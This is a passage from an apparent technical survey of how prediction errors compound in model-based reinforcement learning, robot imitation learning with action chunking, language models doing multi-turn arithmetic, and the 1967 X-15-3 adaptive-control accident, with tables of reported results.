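MOPO's experiments compared two ways of estimating uncertainty: disagreement within the ensemble and the spread of outcomes that each model had learned to predict. Penalizing either one worked significantly better than no penalty. The two were about equally good on a standard set of tasks, but the learned spread was better on tasks that required behaviour unlike that in the recordings.

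In theory, the penalty should be the distance between the predicted and the true dynamics. Nobody can measure that distance without knowing the true dynamics, so every practical penalty is a proxy, as *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. Disagreement between models is a poor proxy when they all make the same mistake. If all five car models make a tyre's sideways force proportional to its slip angle, and the recordings contain no skids, they may all give the fast option a value of about 9. The penalty is then close to zero, and the planner takes the bend fast.

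Averaging the models has the same limit. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good plans, a single model overrates the plan it ranks highest by 3.2σ. Averaging the estimates of five models reduces this to 1.4σ if their errors are independent, but only to 2.5σ if half of the variance of each error is common to all five. With that much shared error, even infinitely many models would only reduce it to 2.3σ. Models that share their training data, design and simplifying assumptions probably have much of their error in common.

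Penalties also have a drawback when they work as intended. *SAFER* points out that a planner that stays where the model is reliable gives up any improvement that lies beyond the data. In its approach, an expert labels staged examples of the failures a planner would run into, and the model is then refit on the states the planner actually reaches.

### One model call instead of a rollout

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, from October 2026, removes the step-by-step rollout from policy training. It builds on TD-MPC2, a method that compresses each observation into a list of numbers, predicts how the list changes one step at a time, and searches over action sequences before every real action. In the chunk-wise version, the policy proposes several actions at once and the model predicts all the resulting states in a single call. Training then changes the policy in the direction that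 raises the predicted reward. The robot carries out only the first action of each chunk before calling the policy again, so it still reacts to every observation. In imitation learning, by contrast, the benefit of action chunking comes from carrying out the whole chunk.

The paper focuses on the training signal. To improve a policy through a model, the algorithm must calculate how a small change in the policy would affect every later state. In an ordinary rollout, each step multiplies this effect by the sensitivity of the next state to the current one. Over many steps, the product can explode or vanish, for the same reason that a small prediction error can grow or fade.

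The experiments used a simulated humanoid robot that takes 61 numbers as its action. To isolate the effect of the chunk-wise model, the paper kept the chunk-wise policy and replaced the model with a one-step one. It also tried adding TD-MPC2's search over action sequences to the full method. The best average returns were:

| Task | Chunk-wise model | One-step model | Chunk-wise model with search |
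|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 954 | 22 | 931 |
| Running | 629 | 10 | 865 |
| Stairs | 61 | 37 | 72 |
| Slide | 266 | 36 | 391 |

The drop from 954 to 22 is weak evidence about forecast errors, because the main experiments used chunks of only three steps, which leaves little time for errors to build up. The paper attributes the drop to the unstable training signal, and shows that the signal fluctuated widely in an older method that trains through one-step rollouts.

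The chunk-wise model had a lower prediction error than a one-step model, but its error still rose with chunk length. Performance was best with chunks of two and four steps and fell at five.

Across 19 humanoid tasks, with three training runs per task, the method did better on average than TD-MPC2 and four other methods. Training took about half as long as with TD-MPC2, and choosing an action took 1.4 milliseconds instead of 40.8, because the method does not search. On a real four-legged robot that had to stand on its hind legs for 20 seconds, the method's policy succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and a policy trained with SAC succeeded in 4 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

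### Does a more accurate model plan better?

Engineers often choose between versions of a model by their one-step error. Cheung and He tested this practice in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026), using a model that predicts summaries of camera images. They continued training the model and tested a planner after every pass through the data. The first pass improved prediction by 32% and raised the planner's success rate by 4.4 percentage points. Over the next fifteen checkpoints (saved versions of the model), prediction improved by another 15%, but one-step error had almost no correlation with success (−0.01). Success still had room to improve, since it began at only 80% in the situations the training data covered least.

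In another experiment, greater accuracy came with worse planning. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reproduced LeWorldModel on its simplest task, TwoRoom, in which a dot has to reach a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. The model turns each image into 192 numbers and predicts how they change. The planner looks for the action sequence whose predicted final numbers are closest to those of the goal image, carries out the whole sequence, then plans again.

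Singh compared the checkpoint that LeWorldModel's developers had released with two of his own, one from before and one from after he corrected several mistakes in his training set-up. The one-step error is relative to a forecast that nothing moves, which would score 1. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts of up to 50 steps:

| Checkpoint | One-step error | Success, goal 25 steps away | Success, goal 100 steps away | Average final distance, goal 100 steps away |
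|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early one | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 40.5 |
| Released one | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 122.5 |
| Singh's corrected one | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 116.6 |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 111.1 |

Success rose with accuracy for near goals, but for far goals the least accurate checkpoint was by far the best. The other two reached far goals more often than random actions did, but they tended to overshoot and ended up farther from the goal on average. Tripling the number of steps raised the success rate of the least accurate checkpoint to 80%, but those of the others only to 14% and 26%.

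Accuracy may not have caused the overshooting. Singh suggests that a sharper model may lead the search to commit to nearly maximal actions, but he did not test this. The least accurate checkpoint also received only one image at a time, while the others received three. Each checkpoint came from a single training run.

A follow-up paper, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), argues that the model already contains what it needs for far goals and that the problem is what the planner optimises. This is plausible because each plan covers only about 25 steps. When the goal is 100 steps away, the planner has to measure partial progress by the distance between two lists of numbers, which may be a poor guide to the way through the door.

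The results also depend heavily on the test protocol. LeWorldModel's paper and its published code specify different tests, and the released checkpoint reached 84% of goals under one and 14% under the other. When Singh used the targets in the recordings as goals, it reached 8%. The far goals were also unusual, because only recordings that ran to the time limit were long enough to supply them, and in nearly all of these the policy that made the recordings had failed to reach its own target.

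Tiny changes to the model also affected planning. Singh recalculated the stored averages in one layer of a network without changing its weights. The prediction loss changed by less than 2%, but the outcome changed in 7 of 50 planning attempts.

*HaM-World* (2026) shows another way in which a single error figure can mislead. Its model has a memory of past observations, and part of its internal state follows equations like those for position, momentum and energy in physics. The paper compares it with TD-MPC2 on simulated control tasks. The squared errors of their forecasts were:

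| Task | HaM-World, 3 steps | HaM-World, 7 steps | HaM-World, 20 steps | TD-MPC2, 3 steps | TD-MPC2, 7 steps | TD-MPC2, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning an object with a finger | 0.72 | 2.53 | 11.55 | 3.48 | 3.61 | 3.90 |
| Reaching with an arm | 1.28 | 3.68 | 14.05 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 3.68 |
| Running on two legs | 1.21 | 2.74 | 9.45 | 4.28 | 4.47 | 4.91 |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 0.77 | 1.97 | 7.30 | 4.66 | 4.87 | 5.34 |

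On every task, HaM-World had a lower error than TD-MPC2 at 3 steps but a higher error at 20. HaM-World's error grew 8- to 16-fold over that range, while TD-MPC2's grew by 10 to 15%. The error levels are hard to compare, though, because each model's error is measured in its own internal representation, which has 48 numbers for HaM-World and 128 for TD-MPC2.

A further test avoids this problem by using real rewards. The paper put both models in the same 600 situations, had each rank the same 64 action sequences, and then ran all the sequences in the simulator. HaM-World ranked the truly best sequence first in 33% of the situations and TD-MPC2 in 15%, compared with 1.6% expected from guessing. HaM-World's top-ranked sequences also fell short of the best available reward by about half as much as TD-MPC2's.

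HaM-World earned higher returns than TD-MPC2 on all four tasks when each model controlled the system with its own planner. But DreamerV3, whose forecast errors were the largest of the three, earned the highest return on the running task, 216 compared with HaM-World's 184. DreamerV3 trains a policy inside its model and doesn't search when it acts, so the requirements on its model may be different. All these results come from three training runs per task on small, simulated systems.

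### What replanning can and cannot correct

HaM-World's fast-growing error did little harm because its planner rarely depends on long forecasts. The planner uses a method called model predictive control. It plans six steps ahead, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. Each plan starts from the observed state, so errors can accumulate over only six steps.

The paper tested longer plans without retraining the model. With 20-step plans, the return rose by 5% on the cart and pole but fell by 9% in running, 16% in reaching and 86% in spinning. The best length was between 6 and 14 steps, depending on the task. Forecast error probably explains part of the decline, but longer plans also involve choosing more actions, and the planner still tried the same number of candidates.

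Plans can also be too short to reach the goal. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner using five-step rollouts succeeded in 23% of attempts when it never saw the outcome of its actions. Observing and replanning after every step raised this only to 30%. With thirty-step rollouts, which were long enough to reach the goal, the same change raised success from 36% to 52%.

Replanning updates the estimate of the system's current state but doesn't correct the model's prediction errors. Suppose a crosswind pushes a car 1 centimetre to the side at every step, and the model leaves out the wind. If the car follows a 100-step plan without measuring its position, it ends up 1 metre off course. If it replans at every step and cancels the whole measured deviation, it stays 1 centimetre off, because each plan corrects for the last push but doesn't account for the next one. If it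 cancels only a tenth of the deviation each time, it settles 10 centimetres off course. With either form of replanning, the error stops growing but doesn't disappear unless the controller also learns from always missing on the same side.

Replanning also depends on actions taking effect promptly. When *HaM-World* delayed every action in the spinning task by two steps, without retraining the model, the return fell from 254 to 74. Making the object 50% heavier reduced the return only to 211.

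Some mistakes become visible only when it is too late to correct them. For example, a car may approach a stop line at 20 metres a second with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres a second every second, while the planner's model uses a value of 6. The car needs 40 metres to stop, but the planner starts braking 33 metres before the line. Each new observation then shows that the car is going too fast, but the brakes are already fully on, and it crosses the line at about 8 metres a second. The same thing will happen at every later stop line until someone refits the model to data from hard braking.

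## Experiments on imitation in simulators, on robots and in language models

In theory, whether a small error on the states an expert visits reduces performance more over a longer horizon depends on the assumptions. Experiments can show what happens in particular tasks, because an experimenter can change the length of a task, the demonstrator or the number of actions between observations while holding everything else fixed.

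### Longer tasks with the same number of demonstrations

Foster and colleagues tested their horizon-free bound by training imitators on tasks of different lengths. For each task, they recorded a fixed number of runs by an expert neural network, trained a new network of the same design on the recordings, and measured how much less reward the new network earned. They scaled the rewards so that longer tasks didn't offer more total reward.

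Two of the tasks are equally difficult at any length. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure must keep walking, and in BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots at enemies. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, the lost reward stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. Under the older analysis, in which any mistake can lose the whole reward, the loss could have grown tenfold.

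These experiments met the main conditions of the theorem. The imitator had the same design as the expert, so in principle it could copy the expert exactly. It used the same parameters at every step, the expert was deterministic, and training minimised log loss. Longer demonstrations contain more examples of the same rule, which may explain the improvement in BeamRider.

Walker2d fits the theorem less well than BeamRider, because the horizon-free bound guarantees very little when actions are continuous. Even so, errors evidently didn't compound exponentially there, which is compatible with the exponential lower bound because that bound concerns the worst systems rather than typical ones.

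The loss did grow with the horizon in the other two tasks. The growth was slight in a simple driving game, where a car has to change lanes to avoid obstacles and reach a goal. In the other task, a small language model reads a string of three kinds of brackets and has to close all the open ones in the right order. The loss there grew clearly with the horizon, which is the number of brackets still to write.

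Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the more complicated rule needed to complete a longer string of brackets, which gives the imitator more to learn from the same number of demonstrations. They found that the expert network's weights grew with the horizon, much more for the brackets than for the driving game. This is consistent with their bound, which is higher when there are more candidate policies, but the size of the weights is only a rough measure of complexity. A single wrong bracket also spoils the whole answer, so the ordinary build-up of permanent mistakes may account for part of the loss.

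Experiments on Walker2d also tested whether on-expert error predicts performance. Training on log loss and on squared distance produced about equally good policies. Error on held-out recordings predicted a policy's reward well with log loss but less well with squared distance, where some policies with nearly the same error earned very different rewards.

### Executing several actions without looking

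Zhang and colleagues tested action chunking on a stable system of the kind that Simchowitz and colleagues had designed to make imitation fail. They trained policies that predict between 1 and 16 actions at a time, and all fitted the demonstrations almost perfectly, with a training error of at most one millionth. The policy that predicted one action at a time still strayed exponentially from the expert, while longer chunks kept the error under control. Chunking helped even though the researchers didn't enforce the theory's stability condition on the predicted action sequences.

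Zhang and colleagues' main robot test was Tool Hang, a difficult simulated task for a robot arm. Human demonstrators pause and remember what they have just done, and chunking might help only because it copies such habits. To rule this out, the researchers trained a policy on human data, switched off its randomness, and used its successful runs as the demonstrations. The imitator received the full state, so it had access to everything that influenced the demonstrator.

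Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action helped much less, as the theory implies. The success rate fell again for very long chunks because the arm can't respond to anything while it executes a chunk, and 32 actions take about 1.6 seconds.

Chunking made the results far worse on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without the inner controller that keeps a robot arm stable. This supports the theoretical claim that chunking depends on stability.

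For such robots, the theory implies that the expert should be disturbed during some demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues compared this with DAgger and with DART, a method that also disturbs the expert but works in rounds and fits the noise to the imitator's errors. On HalfCheetah, adding simple noise in a single round of data collection worked about as well as DAgger or DART. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, it gave reliable results, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. The paper attributes this to poor runs by DAgger's partly trained policies and to overly strong noise in DART.

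The strongest noise on HalfCheetah changed each action by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Imitators did well when trained on the actions the expert intended, but failed catastrophically when trained on the noisy actions. Stronger noise generally worked better, up to a limit. The proportion of runs without noise made little difference once there were enough runs with it.

The comparison with DAgger has limits. Zhang and colleagues tried several noise levels on each robot, and someone who can't test policies freely would have to guess the right level. On Humanoid, strong noise also made the expert fall over, which ended the run early.

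### Acting on an old observation

Most robot demonstrations come from people, and with these demonstrations chunking may help for reasons other than stability. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, from August 2026, tests three possible reasons. Chunks may reproduce the smooth, connected movements of a human demonstrator. They may reduce the number of decisions, and so the number of chances to go wrong. Or the network may learn more about the task if it has to predict many actions during training.

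The paper's main tool is a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation several steps old. It doesn't commit to a sequence of movements, and it makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy. If it performs as well as chunking, neither commitment nor fewer decisions can be essential to chunking's success.

The largest test used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. A single network learned all 90 tasks from camera images, predicting 20 actions at a time. The paper then ran the same trained network in different ways. It could execute only the first action before looking again, execute ten, or always use the action that it had predicted for the present moment from an older image. The table also includes Libero-10, a smaller set, and four tasks from another collection, Robomimic. The last column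 shows a variant that picks a new delay at random at every step. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
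| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, a fixed delay of five steps (a quarter of a second) worked better than chunking, so the benefit of chunking there can't depend on committing to a plan or making fewer decisions. Learning to predict many actions doesn't explain the benefit either. It did help a policy that executes one action at a time, but a network trained only to act on a delayed image did about as well as one trained on chunks and run with the same delay.

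On Libero-90, the network predicted the demonstrator's action most accurately from an image ten steps old. Part of the reason is that people don't react only to what they see now. If the demonstrators had responded only to the current state, older images could not have been more informative than a full view of that state.

Pauses are one example. Suppose that to open a drawer, a demonstrator always moves the arm to the handle, waits ten steps and then pulls. Each demonstration then records ten "wait" actions and one "pull" in the same position. A policy that sees only the current image and copies these proportions will wait ten steps on average, but in 6% of attempts it will wait at least 30. A policy that always chooses the most common action will wait forever. Also giving the policy an image from before the pause solves the problem, because it shows how far the arm had got at a known time.

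Memory does not fully explain why chunking helps. For each Libero-90 task, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* measured how much more accurately the best delayed policy predicted the demonstrator's actions than an ordinary policy did. This difference had little correlation with the benefit of chunking, and chunking helped substantially even in some tasks where the difference was almost zero. But the measure may be too coarse to settle the question, because it averages over whole demonstrations. In the drawer task, the two policies differed noticeably only around the pause, and a single bad pause can ruin an attempt.

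### Why an old observation can slow the growth of errors

The paper's other explanation is that earlier observations contain less accumulated error. The paper proves this for systems in which one step never enlarges the gap between two states and a change in the action changes the next state by at most the same amount. The proof also assumes that the imitator's action changes by at most one unit per unit of change in the state.

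Suppose the imitator is a distance d from the expert's path, and its error on states the expert visits is at most ε. Its action can then differ from the expert's by up to d + ε. This difference adds to the existing distance, so the new distance can be 2d + ε. If this happens at every step, the distance after H steps is on the order of 2^H × ε.

Such growth can occur in a very simple system. The next state is x + u, where u is the action, and every run starts at x = 0. The expert chooses u = −x and so stays at zero. An imitator that has learned u = x + ε is wrong by only ε at x = 0, the only state in the recordings, but its deviation from zero roughly doubles at every step. With ε = 0.001, the deviation exceeds 1 after ten steps.

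Now suppose the policy executes chunks of k actions, or always acts on an observation k steps old. During the next k steps, each action depends on an earlier gap of at most d, so the total can grow only to about (k+1)d. The bound over H steps becomes

(k+1)^(H/k) × ε

apart from a constant. For H = 100, the factor is about 10³⁰ for an ordinary policy, 26 billion for k = 10 and 2,601 for k = 50. The paper also proves that chunking can't do better than this in the worst case, so under these assumptions it has no advantage over a delay.

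Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives a different result, that sufficiently long chunks stop the growth entirely, because it assumes that gaps fade over time. The delayed-policy theorem assumes only that gaps don't grow by themselves. Both theorems also require the policy to predict the later actions as accurately as the next one, which becomes harder as k increases.

Neither exponential factor realistically predicts how errors grow on a robot arm. If the inner controller moves the arm almost exactly to the commanded position, the arm's previous position has little effect on where it ends up. The bound then grows in proportion to H² for an ordinary policy, and to H²/k with chunks or a delay.

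### Several predictors in one network

A fixed delay performed worse than chunking on the Robomimic tasks, by more than 20 percentage points on Tool Hang. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* proposes that a chunking network works like an ensemble. During training, it learns to predict the same action separately from the current image and from each of several earlier ones. Executing a chunk uses each of these predictors in turn, while a fixed delay uses only one.

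The random-delay policy tests this idea by drawing on all the predictors but making a new prediction at every step, so it never follows a single plan. As the table shows, it came within about three and a half points of chunking on every task and did better on Libero-90. Another variant used the delays in the same order as a chunk would, but made a new prediction each time, and did as well as chunking on all the tasks tested.

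The usual benefit of an ensemble, that averaging cancels errors, is a less certain explanation for the success of random delays. On the Robomimic tasks, averaging the predictions for the last several delays gave a lower prediction error than ordinary chunking. But on Tool Hang, the averaged policy succeeded in only 42.2% of attempts, compared with 71.8% for random delays. More accurate predictions therefore can't be the main reason random delays work so well there.

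A real ensemble of five separately trained networks helped much more. The best versions raised the success rate from 12.6% to 41.5% on Transport and from 75.2% to 87.6% on Tool Hang, which suggests that many failures came from errors specific to one network. On Libero, the advantage of chunking over single actions shrank with more data, from 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task to 31 with 25 and 20 with 50, as one would expect if estimation error is part of the problem.

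The paper repeated the comparison on a real Franka robot arm, which had to put a carrot in a bowl, take bread out of a toaster and put a piece of sushi in a cup. For each task, the researchers collected 50 demonstrations and tested every method 50 times. Chunking clearly beat acting on the latest available image. A longer fixed delay also helped, but generally less than chunking, while random delays helped as much as chunking or more. The researchers chose the chunk lengths and delays in advance, so they couldn't have tuned them to the results.

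These experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. Committing to a sequence does matter at higher rates. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies could not replace chunking, but performance improved significantly when the policy executed actions in groups of five. People correct their movements only about 2 to 10 times a second, so at this rate several recorded actions in a row belong to one human decision.

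### Demonstrators with and without a memory

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, also from August 2026, changes the demonstrator instead of the policy. Its policies took only the two latest camera frames as input, predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them before taking new frames. The four simulated tasks were screwing a leg into a table, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and completing a series of kitchen chores.

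With human demonstrations, the imitator's success rate first rose and then fell as it executed more actions between observations. With demonstrations from a program or a trained policy that used only information available to the imitator, success was highest when the imitator took a new observation after every action, and it fell almost steadily as the number of actions between observations increased. When the researchers gave the program in the table-leg task pauses, hidden plans and repeated attempts at alignment, the success rate again rose and then fell.

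The failures also looked like memory problems. In the table-leg task, policies that took a new observation after every action often lined up the leg repeatedly without inserting it. Two frames don't show how many times the robot has already tried. Executing a longer sequence of actions before observing again carries the robot past the point where it would otherwise start over.

The study tested compounding errors directly with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person decides when the expert should take over. In each round, the researchers collected 50 failed runs and marked when each began to go wrong. The scripted expert took over from that point, and the researchers added 40 successful corrections to the original 200 demonstrations. They ran three rounds for each combination of five execution lengths and two kinds of expert, examining 1,500 failures by hand. If long executions help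 mainly by limiting compounding errors, the corrections should help most at short execution lengths, where the policy observes more often, and the best execution length should shrink.

The best length did not noticeably change for the expert with a memory and became slightly shorter for the expert without one. The corrections fixed ordinary errors such as missed insertions, but not the endless realignments. This makes sense, because an expert who pauses and repeats movements will also do so while correcting. HG-DAgger gives the policy more examples from the states it reaches, but the policy still receives only the last two frames.

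The amount of data had a larger effect, but only when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations from the expert without a memory, executing four actions at a time worked best, but this advantage disappeared with 200 or more. Both this comparison and the HG-DAgger test used only the table-leg task, so compounding errors may matter more on other tasks.

If the problem is missing memory, showing the policy more past frames should solve it. With 16 or 20 frames and 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, it became best for the policy to take a new observation after every one or two actions. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with a memory, the best long-memory policy succeeded in 93.2% of attempts and the best two-frame policy in 90.6%.

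The gain was larger in two real tasks for a pair of robot arms. One was to shake a single pill out of a bottle, and the other was to slide a slip of paper into a tight plastic bag. The success rates in per cent, from 20 attempts each, were:

| Frames seen | Pill, 2 actions | Pill, 4 actions | Pill, 8 actions | Paper, 2 actions | Paper, 4 actions | Paper, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
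| 8 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 85 | 70 | 55 |
| 12 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 65 | 65 |

Executing eight actions before observing again worked best when the network was given two frames, but executing two actions worked best when it was given eight frames. Each figure comes from only twenty attempts and so has a wide margin of error, but both tasks show the same reversal. Twelve frames were no better than eight, probably because a longer history gives the network more to learn from the same demonstrations.

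### How much stability explains

Stability can't fully explain the benefit of chunking in these results. A robot that hovers over a table leg until time runs out is stuck because its policy can't identify which step of the task it is on, not because its errors grew in an unstable loop. Neither a more stable system nor corrections from the same expert would supply the information it lacks. Stability also can't explain why giving the policy more past frames should remove the advantage of chunking, unless the extra frames also happen to make the policy's reactions more accurate.

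The Tool Hang result of Zhang and colleagues is still evidence on the other side, because chunking helped there even though the demonstrator had no memory. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* suggests two reasons for the conflict. First, Zhang and colleagues' imitators had only 50 or 100 demonstrations, and the paper itself found that even imitators of a memoryless expert do better with chunks when data are scarce. Second, Zhang and colleagues' expert succeeded only about 70% of the time and they kept only the successful runs, which could make the expert look as if it had a memory. The second reason is less convincing for a deterministic expert, because its action in a given state is the same whether or not the run later succeeds.

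Apart from this dispute, the findings are compatible with the theory. The theorems show only that reacting at every step can make errors grow. An imitator with enough varied data can learn the right corrections, which makes its feedback loop stable without chunking. The scripted expert for the gear task included small random variations in its actions because perfect insertions would have given the imitator too narrow a range of states to learn from. Stability also explains why robot arms tolerate long periods without observation and HalfCheetah does not, which a theory based on memory alone would not predict.

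### Language models that read their own mistakes

A language model's earlier output is part of its next input, so its mistakes can also affect its later output. In the simplest account, it makes mistakes at a constant rate and never repairs them. The chance of a faultless run then falls to one half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

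In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the error rate is constant. They gave language models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or other knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best one tested, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of the runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

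A wrong total carries over to every later turn, as an error does in a rollout with L = 1. Sinha and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was correct. This accuracy would stay level if the error rate were constant, but it fell as the conversation went on.

Accuracy could fall in later turns because long inputs are harder to process, or because the model's earlier errors lead to new ones. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at the same later turn. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. But the more errors the history contained, the lower the accuracy became. Since the length was the same,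 the errors themselves must have made new mistakes more likely.

Whether errors level off or keep growing depends on the strength of this feedback, as it does when people learn from each other's choices. If the error rate is 1% plus k times the share of errors in the history, it settles at 2% for k = 0.5 and at 10% for k = 0.9, but for k = 1 or more it keeps rising until nearly every answer is wrong.

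In language models, errors may lead to more errors for a different reason than in a robot in an unfamiliar position. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models are trained to predict likely text. A text with many errors is likely to contain more, so a model that predicts text well would continue the errors instead of answering correctly. Larger models made fewer mistakes overall, but earlier errors affected them at least as much. Combining several answers from a smaller model did not reproduce the benefit of size, whereas ensembles gave large gains in the robot experiments.

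Earlier mistakes did not affect "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions in one turn, while R1, its thinking version, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, which corresponds to a constant error rate of about 0.03% per step. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the step counts are weak evidence about the limits of current ones.

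The experiment with altered histories also suggests a remedy for models that do react to their mistakes: a program could check each answer and correct the record. Accuracy at turn 100 was much higher with a fully correct history, so this would prevent some later errors as well as the current one. Another option is to use DAgger with a stronger model as the expert. One round of DAgger greatly improved the air-hockey student, but that student controlled a simulated robot, and the benefit may not carry over to text. For the running total, the accuracy with an error-free history shows roughly how much a model could gain by learning to ignore its mistakes. That training alone would not remove the errors caused by the length of the conversation.

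## Records from vehicles and plants in operation

A failure in service usually happens only once, so investigators cannot repeat it with one condition changed, as a researcher can with an experiment. They must use only what the instruments and radios recorded to infer whether an error in a model caused the failure.

### The last flight of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft of the US Air Force and NASA. It dropped from the wing of a bomber, climbed almost out of the atmosphere and glided back to land. Small movements of its tail surfaces turned it sharply in dense air but had almost no effect at the top of the climb, where small rocket thrusters turned it instead.

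One of the three X-15s, the X-15-3, had an adaptive control system called the MH-96 to cope with this range. The system's gain determined how far it moved the tail surfaces when the aircraft's rotation differed from what the pilot had asked for. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 set this gain without measuring the air. It raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate, on the verge of instability, and then held the oscillation below a preset size. Its reference model was only a target for the aircraft's response, but the system also relied on a built-in assumption that could be wrong, which was that the signal in one frequency band shows how close the gain is to its limit.

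This assumption could fail in two ways. Electrical noise, turbulence and busy piloting produced signals in the same frequency band as the oscillation, so the system lowered the gain too far. Very large signals saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the system raised the gain past the limit. The gain was too low or too high on every flight, usually without the pilot noticing, but on two flights saturation made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

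On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. The timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, gives these events:

| Minutes and seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | A motor in a wing-tip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1:33–1:53 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment, banks too far, and the nose begins to drift to the right |
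| 2:58 | Adams switches to manual control of the thrusters |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 makes the tail surfaces swing back and forth at full speed |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

*Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, by Thompson and Welsh, describes two ways the adaptive system contributed. First, the electrical noise repeatedly drove the gain down. This would hardly have mattered in dense air, but the MH-96 also used the gain to control when its automatic thrusters switched on, so they stayed off for most of the time above the atmosphere. The cockpit had no indicator to show this. Adams eventually took over the thrusters by hand, apparently misread a display, and turned the nose further from the direction of flight until it was 90 degrees off.

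The opposite error occurred in the spin. Adams's large commands and the fast rotation masked the signals that normally lowered the gain, so the gain rose to its maximum and stayed there. As the aircraft fell into denser air, the tail surfaces became far more effective, and the loop became unstable. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so Adams lost control of both, and the pitching grew until it tore the aircraft apart.

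This failure took seconds, unlike the slow drift of settings that Rohrs and colleagues later demonstrated in other adaptive controllers. Hägglund and Åström later proposed suspending adaptation when a signal reaches its limit, which addresses this kind of failure more directly.

### What the investigators blamed

The telemetry recorded the gain, the tail's movements and the order of events, but the investigators had to infer why Adams let the heading drift and which fault mattered most.

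According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, the accident board concluded that the MH-96 had caused the breakup. The board attributed the earlier drift to distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. It also found that the electrical disturbance had degraded control and added to Adams's workload. It recommended adding a heading display to the control room and medically screening pilots for vertigo.

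Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the organisation around the pilot. Nobody had required environmental tests of the experiment that arced. The main attitude display had two modes, and Adams seems to have responded to one as if it were the other. Ground controllers saw erratic data and heard him report warning lights, but they didn't abort the flight. Just 36 seconds before he reported the spin, they told him he was in "real good shape". Barshi and colleagues think that an early abort would very likely have saved the flight, and that Adams would probably have prevented the final oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control.

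Thompson and Welsh also say that faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final loss of control. They still give the adaptive system part of the blame, because in theory it should have worked despite such practical limits.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky offer an explanation based on model error. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and assumed that the electrical fault had made one tail surface 80% less effective. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and spun, much as the real one had. With a modern adaptive controller, it completed the flight despite the same fault. They conclude that the fault had changed the aircraft too much for a controller designed around its normal dynamics.

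However, the 80% loss is an assumption. Dydek and colleagues worked from the radio transcript because they had no flight data. Thompson and Welsh had telemetry, and they describe lowered gains and idle thrusters rather than a lasting loss of one surface. The simulation also failed to reproduce the excessive wing rocking and the recovery from the spin. It shows only that a sudden change in the dynamics could have caused much of the sequence.

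### Accurate forecasts and poor driving

ALVINN, a neural network that drove a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University, brought cloned steering policies to real roads around 1990. Pomerleau reports in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that it learned from a human driver's example in under five minutes. It drove on paved and unpaved single-lane roads, and on multi-lane roads with and without lines.

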